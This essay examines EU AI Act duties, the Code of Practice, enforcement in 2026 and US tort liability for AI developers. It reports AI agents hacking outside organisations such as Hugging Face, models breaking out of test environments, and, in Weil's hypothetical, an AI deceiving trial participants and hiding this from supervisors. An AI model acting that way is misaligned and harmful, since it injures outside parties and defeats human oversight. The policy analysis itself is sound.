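A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. It also counts if it serves a purpose in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A company can exempt an Annex III system by documenting why the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only organises files before a person decides.

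The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the provider. Before the sale, the provider has to go through five steps:

1. It builds the system to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, with staff accountable for each.
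3. It writes technical documentation that would let an authority check the first step.
4. It carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the requirements.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database.

If the provider later changes the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

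For the fourth step, conformity assessment, Article 43 requires providers in seven of the eight areas to check their own procedures, documents and design against the requirements. No outsider reviews the result before the system goes on sale. Biometrics is the exception. According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a provider of biometric systems that has applied harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and review by a notified body, an outside testing organisation that a member state has approved. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write to add detail to the law. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use the notified body. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure that already governs them, which often involves an outside body too.

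Self-assessment still has some value because the provider must sign a declaration that an authority can later compare with its records, and national authorities can fine the provider for breaking the rules. But the declaration is evidence for use after a complaint, and self-assessment gives no one outside the company a chance to stop a bad system before people rely on it.

### Reports of serious incidents

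Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
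- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than California's SB 53 in that a single injury or an unlawful pattern of rejected job applications can be enough. But like most of SB 53's categories, it requires that harm has already occurred.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has failed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

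### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

No company has to follow the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cobalt, a law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

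The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. Under Article 43, every provider of biometric systems would have needed a notified body if there were no harmonised standards, and member states had been slow to make arrangements for appointing these bodies. Member states also had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national office would act as the single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had done so in March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

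The postponement should worry supporters of licensing. Conformity assessment requires less work from the state than a licence would, since most providers assess themselves, yet the EU still could not prepare in the two years it had allowed. A licensing law for frontier models would need agreed tests and trained examiners as soon as it took effect.

### Models with systemic risk

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this risk by a model's unusually powerful capabilities and their possible large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The risks the Commission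 lists include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU rules cover some models that SB 53 leaves out. The Commission can change the threshold and can also add a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable.

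The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan training runs in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer is released from the heavier duties for that model, which can reduce the waste that Shavell expected from a single standard for everyone.

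Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

A developer could meet each of these duties well or badly, and the Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how many days count as undue delay. Most of the detail is in a separate document.

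### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* with contributions from industry and civil society, and the AI Office published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that does not must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

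Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to developers that follow harmonised standards, meaning that regulators assume they are complying with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories of the code of practice as having this presumption too, but the code carries less legal weight, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

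*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have also signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still subject to Article 55 but not to the code's specific deadlines, so the Commission would have to rely on the Act's general wording to argue that Meta had reported an incident too late.

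Signatories must write a safety framework, as large developers must under California's SB 53, but the code specifies more of its contents. The framework has to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and state which tiers the developer considers acceptable and why. The developer also commits to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or not release it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, though under the code the developer still judges the risks itself, by criteria it chose.

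The other main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the developer decided to go ahead. It also includes reports from outside evaluators, whom the developer must generally involve unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or that it could not find anyone qualified. Developers have to finish assessing the risks before release, and the AI Office should receive the report by the day of release. But a developer acting in good faith may send a short interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. A company that releases a model every two weeks could therefore release its next one before the AI Office had read the full report on the last. Summaries of the code, such as one by the law firm BCLP, describe a somewhat stricter deadline, with the report due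 before release.

For serious incidents, the code copies Article 73's deadlines and adds one of its own.

| What happened | High-risk system: report to the national authority within | Model with systemic risk: report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate category | 5 days |
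| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

For models, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model played a part in the incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

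A near miss is generally not reportable on its own, because every category except cybersecurity breaches requires actual harm. A developer would not have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and was caught before it affected anything outside. The AI Office may still learn of near misses after a related serious incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers following the code should track relevant information throughout a model's life and include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident.

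The code is much more useful than SB 53 for the incidents of 2026 because it has a category for cybersecurity breaches. A signatory whose weights were stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

### From the first notice to the final report

Suppose an American company that has signed the code plans its first model above the threshold, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. California's law would not apply, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP. In Europe, the company would have the following duties.

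| Date | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | It learns that the training run will cross the threshold | Notify the Commission by 15 February |
| 15 February | It sends the notice | Adopt a safety framework by 15 March, and at least two weeks before release; send it to the AI Office within five business days |
| February to May | It trains the model | Test at set points during training; complete a full risk assessment before release |
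| 1 June | It releases the model in Europe | Send the Model Report that day, or an interim version that day and the rest by 22 June |
| 3 September | It learns that an agent running on its model has wrecked a power grid's control equipment | Send a first report to the AI Office by 5 September |
| 6 September | It learns that the power cut killed a hospital patient | Report the death by 16 September |
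| Until it resolves the incident | It investigates and adds safeguards | Send updates at least every four weeks, the first by 3 October |
| 1 November | It resolves the incident | Send a final report by 31 December |

Between February and June the Commission can read the framework, ask questions and object, but the company does not need its approval and may release the model on 1 June even if the Commission has not replied.

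The grid operator would also have to warn its national cybersecurity authority, usually within a day, under a separate EU law. If the agent was part of a high-risk system, the company that sold the system would normally have to report under Article 73 too, but in September 2027 the high-risk rules will not take effect for another three months.

None of these reports compensates the patient's family. The family would have to sue, probably under national law or the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

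### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access to a model the European Commission can require. A developer may have to hand over the model's source code and weights, or give evaluators the same access as its own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Such logs could reveal the test questions, and the developer could then train its next model to answer them correctly. None of the three American state laws gives officials comparable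 access.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept binding commitments from the developer. A developer that ignores such a measure, refuses access or breaks its other duties faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

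Fines on that scale can change a company's decisions. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, so the $200 million precaution from the earlier example would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of the maximum fine by just over 13 percentage points. However, the Commission might never impose the maximum, and a start-up with little turnover faces at most €15 million, far less than the precaution costs. The judgment-proof problem therefore remains in Europe for small developers of dangerous models.

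The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence of an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill in the United States, the regulation does not require the Commission to persuade a court first.

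This power comes close to a veto over release, but the model goes on sale unless officials act, as with the shutdown power that Newsom proposed. The regulation cites as its legal basis the parts of the Act that let the Commission arrange evaluations and set procedures for fines, and a developer could challenge the power by arguing that a ban on sales goes beyond procedure.

These measures apply only to the European market. An EU order could not stop a developer from running the same model in California, and a recall could not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

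### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, adds that supervision had been very cooperative until then and that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

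Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

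In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for the companies "to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but reports of enforcement up to early December describe requests and meetings, with no fines or recalls. Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether the law works.

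Early reporting under the Act has been uneven. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, although California's law did not require a report. It did not report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, or that they had taken over a German website. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the office had received no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems episode and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' account.

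Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on which account is right. If the agents only fetched public information, they caused no serious incident, but if they attacked the registry, that might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be, and that OpenAI seems to have read the reporting duty narrowly. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe a wider problem, which is that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

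### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission and many lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the events of July. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one was a prototype that the company never meant to release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

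The Commission answered that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That fits the code, which requires developers to test models during training and secure unreleased weights. It also makes practical sense, because if the duties began only at release, developers would not have to assess a model beforehand.

The Commission's argument is strong for a model on its way to the market but weaker for one that was never going to be placed on it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, such as testing a system on patients. The phrase poorly describes an escape from a sealed environment, even one that had real effects because it ended on another company's servers.

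Internal use other than testing is easier to bring under the law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes, which does not extend to models with systemic risk. A developer that uses a powerful model to write its software would therefore have trouble arguing that the model is not yet in service.

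Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If the courts accepted the narrow reading, a company could test its most dangerous model indefinitely and not have to report its escape to the EU. The EU could close this gap by amending the testing exemption to end when a test affects anyone outside the company.

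### Too heavy, or too trusting

Companies complain that the rules are too demanding. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises technology companies, writes that the code imposes extensive obligations, including instructions on internal audit and responsibility that may conflict with a company's existing practices. The EU has partly accepted this complaint for high-risk systems by postponing the rules. A small company that sells software for screening job applicants has to produce much the same documents as a large one, and the effort is largely wasted if its product is harmless.

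The complaint is less convincing for frontier models. Few companies train models above the threshold, and most of them had already promised to write frameworks, test for dangerous capabilities and protect their weights. These companies also spend so much on training that documenting it adds little to their costs. The AI Office would do more serious harm if it delayed useful models or kept them out of Europe, but it cannot make a developer wait for its approval.

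Critics on the other side say that the rules give companies too much discretion, since developers choose the tests, judge the results and decide which risks are acceptable. Stelling and colleagues' scores for companies' safety frameworks support this concern, though they did not measure compliance with the code. The companies scored badly on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which the code leaves them to decide. A signatory could follow the code's procedure and still set its risk limits too high.

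The Commission can check for itself what providers' documents claim, which makes the European system stronger than California's on paper. Its strength in practice depends on how many people are available to do the checking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is roughly one for each provider that received a request in August. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140. The office can call on outside experts, but its own staff must still decide which model to examine and what a worrying result means.

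Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but needs the resources, expertise and political backing to use them. He complained in the summer that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, thinks the information requests are a necessary first step but will not be enough on their own to enforce the Act.

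Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that recalls would prevent the next incident, because a developer can say that it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they expect, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the fault. The Commission could require this of a single company under Article 93 without new legislation. A rule requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment would also be easier to adopt in Europe than in California, because it could be added to a revised code of practice. It would bind only the companies that signed the code, and Meta refused to sign the current one.

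## Tort liability for AI developers

The EU's AI Office can fine a developer or take its model off the market, but it cannot make the developer compensate people injured by the model. Those people have to sue under tort law, which covers most of the harm that people and companies do to others outside a contract, from car crashes to dangerous medicines. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. Tort law applies to a new technology even if no legislature has passed a law about it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers so far.

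### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a company releases a model without checking whether it can write malicious software, and a criminal uses it to make a computer worm that ruins a hospital's equipment. The hospital would have to prove all three elements, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a similar case and suggests that the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.

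Duty is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish, because everyone has to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and emotional distress. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. He wants courts to extend the duty to cover anything a model does that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

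To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done. Industry custom is evidence, but it isn't decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer therefore can't excuse itself for skipping a test by showing that its rivals skipped it too. The paper also argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force, since a court can use them to decide what reasonable care requires.

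The hospital must also show that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. If the skipped test had only a 40% chance of exposing the danger, the worm would probably have been written anyway, and the hospital would lose under the ordinary standard of proof. The developer would then pay nothing for skipping a test that could have prevented four in ten such attacks. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a well-known 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that causation could be found when an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened.

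Evidence of carelessness may also be hard to get, since most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to harm himself, should be enough to put the case before a jury. Courts already allow a similar inference of negligence from accidents that don't normally happen without it.

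### Misuse and published weights

The developer in the example could also argue that the criminal's wrongdoing relieves it of liability. Under the modern rule, this defence succeeds if the defendant could not have foreseen the third party's wrongdoing. AI companies would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen cyberattacks or biological weapons, because their own safety frameworks discuss both at length. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible idea. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such lawsuits would be bad policy, and states could similarly disagree about AI developers' liability.

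Some limit on liability for misuse is sensible. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Making the developer pay for every such theft would discourage it from offering the model to everyone else. Negligence law can distinguish this case from the release of an untested hacking tool.

Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent and harder to prove. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep records of what each user asked for, and a victim's lawyers can demand those records. If the attacker downloaded the model, there may be no such record, and the victim may never learn which model was used. Because victims must prove causation, developers are less likely to be held liable if they choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury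 can find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

Theft of a model's weights does not necessarily protect its developer from liability. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A court could apply the same reasoning to the developer of a stolen model that can help design a pathogen.

### Whether a model is a product

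Under product liability, the claimant instead has to show that a product was defective when it was sold and that the defect caused the injury. If one item in a batch is made incorrectly, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. An AI model's flaws are usually in every copy, so they count as design defects. For these, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is stricter.

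American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. A Missouri appeals court also treated a ride-hailing app as a product, but a California court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

Even a favourable answer would leave gaps, because product liability covers only products that have been sold or distributed. It would not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, and probably would not cover weights published without a commercial motive. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so Hugging Face would have had to sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability for AI can supplement negligence but cannot replace it.

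### Weil's proposal: charge for the catastrophe at the near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to change tort law so that it can deal with catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could collect compensation. This is the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer exist.

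He would first make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems they cannot reliably predict or control. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible if nobody knows how to make the system safe.

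Strict liability does nothing about harms too large to compensate. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes adding punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. They would apply when an AI system causes an accident that the company survives but that could easily have been far worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, and each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

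The calculation needs one more step when the accident itself was unlikely. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that the same flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that the company survives. The developer faces the right incentive if it expects to pay $10 million, so the court has to add $10 billion to the damages whenever such an accident happens. In general,

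extra damages = (chance of catastrophe × size of loss) ÷ chance of the survivable accident.

The award therefore depends heavily on how often warnings occur.

| Chance of a survivable accident | Extra damages for each accident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion |

In the last row, the warning is as rare as the catastrophe, and the award is as large as the catastrophic loss, which nobody could pay. If there is no warning, the developer never pays anything. Weil accepts this limit. His scheme depends on small failures coming before large ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and it offers little protection against a disaster that arrives on Yudkowsky's "first critical try."

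A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings without changing the risk of catastrophe. If it made those accidents ten times rarer, its expected punitive damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million unless the court noticed and raised the award. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion beneath his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This is the right test, but a jury would have to judge how two kinds of failure are related inside a system that its makers do not fully understand.

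### Would a court award it?

An American court could not award the punitive damages Weil proposes today. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Weil also knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that never happened. State courts have the power to change both rules, but he thinks a statute is more likely.

A statute would not remove the constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the accident in the worked example did $50 million of harm, punitive damages under Weil's formula would be 200 times that amount. A court limited to nine times the compensation could add only $450 million. The developer would then treat a $10 million risk as a $450,000 one.

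Some legal authority supports Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, while Weil wants large awards against companies that may have done nothing wrong except take the risk.

The jury would also have to estimate the risk. One expert might testify that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million and another that it was one in a billion, which would cut the award from $10 billion to $10 million. Weil argues in an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that juries only have to be right on average, because companies respond to the damages they expect. He also points out that regulators have to make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a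 jury has seen how the system failed. Both points are fair, but they don't show that juries would be right on average, and a jury looking at a frightening near miss may well overestimate how close it came to catastrophe.

### Could a developer pay?

In the same interview, Weil said that liability insurance coverage tends not to exceed around $10 billion, which is just enough to cover the award in the worked example. California and some other states do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so a developer might have to pay them itself.

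The largest developers can now pay very large awards. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when its first day of trading ended on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $10 billion award would be about 0.6% of that, and the $100 billion award in the table would be less than 6%. High valuations therefore let Weil's scheme work even when warnings are so rare that the awards required exceed what an insurance policy could cover.

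They also weaken the judgment-proof objection to ordinary liability. In the earlier example of a $100 billion catastrophe, a developer certain to be held liable had reason to buy the precaution if a court could collect at least $20 billion from it. Anthropic would have to lose almost 99% of its value to be worth less than that. For disasters of this size, the chance that a developer escapes liability is now a bigger weakness of ordinary liability than the developer's limited ability to pay.

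The objection still applies fully to the worst cases. All of Anthropic's market value would cover less than a fifth of a $10 trillion loss, and the disaster itself could wipe out much of that value. Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026) that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing. That fall removed about $250 billion of value without any accident. A start-up that trains a dangerous model, or a foreign company that publishes one, may have very little to lose.

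Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a company cannot pay damages in full. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% if it adopts none.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
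|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the advanced one would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if it expects a court to treat that as the minimum for reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million and expects to owe no damages. Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his view that negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme. That programme costs twice what the developer expects to lose by taking no precautions, so a company concerned only with its own money would never buy it, even though it is worth having.

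Insolvency can also make a company reckless. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, and might gamble on a faster, riskier project that could earn enough to save it.

### Centrepiece or stopgap

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law a smaller role than Weil does. They see it as a stopgap until legislators regulate frontier AI, and a useful supplement afterwards. Tort law adapts to new facts without new rules, and an industry finds it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. But it does little about diffuse harms such as election interference, and rulings can take years or decades. It also relies on companies to judge their own risks sensibly, and the first developer to release a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

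They also worry that strict liability would suppress useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while other people enjoyed much of the benefit. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, which is better than letting companies leave others to bear the harm. He would deal with overconfident developers by requiring insurance, and with slow courts by having a legislature announce the rules in advance. He also argues that negligence gives developers a reason to take only well-established precautions, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to invent new ones. This is his strongest point, because few precautions are well established.

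The two sides disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. According to Weil's summary, courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution, so a developer that took every known precaution would escape liability. Ramakrishnan disputes this. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable, and he thinks a jury would punish a developer that did.

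Both sides recognise that, under either rule, a company that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for future claimants. If it knew of a danger and released the model anyway, it also risks punitive damages. If, for example, an investigation would cost $5 million and raise the company's expected damages by $50 million, its lawyers have a good reason to advise against it. This incentive discourages searches like Anthropic's review of 141,000 old test runs. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look for harm or disclose it, or that never hired independent investigators.

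In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are now emerging, and that regulation before harm is "urgently required". Weil still gives the better account of what tort law could do if legislators rewrote it, but van der Merwe and colleagues are right that current tort law cannot be the main way to regulate AI.

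### The first American lawsuits

The cases that have reached American courts concern chatbots and individual deaths. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related suits. A settlement compensates the family but leaves no ruling from a higher court, so the finding that a chatbot is a product remains one trial judge's view. Most tort claims settle, which is partly why the law develops slowly.

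OpenAI faces a larger group of suits. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Raine already had a mental illness. The parties therefore dispute both breach and causation. Claimants filed seven more suits in California on one day that November. In December the estate of a woman whose son had killed her brought another, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her.

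Tort law is well suited to these cases because the victims are identifiable, the conversations are on record, and OpenAI can afford to pay. The suits have also brought out allegations about how OpenAI decides when a model is ready for release, a process no regulator had required it to explain. They are weaker evidence of how courts would handle a biological attack, where the attacker might have used several tools and thousands of victims would be claiming against the same assets.

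### Courts and regulators before the harm

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened a second line of inquiry. It confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

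The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices before anyone is hurt, and exaggerating safeguards could count as one. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on these practices, but it can order changes and seek penalties if the company ignores the order. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

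On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

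The nonprofits are seeking from a court what a licensing law would provide, and they face difficulties that such a law would not. Under the California statute, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened has caused no such loss. The nonprofits may have to rely on smaller losses, such as what they have spent responding to the companies' conduct. A judge who agreed with them would have to decide which models the order covered and what a developer must show before resuming work. A licensing statute would answer those questions and give the decision about each model to people who can test it.

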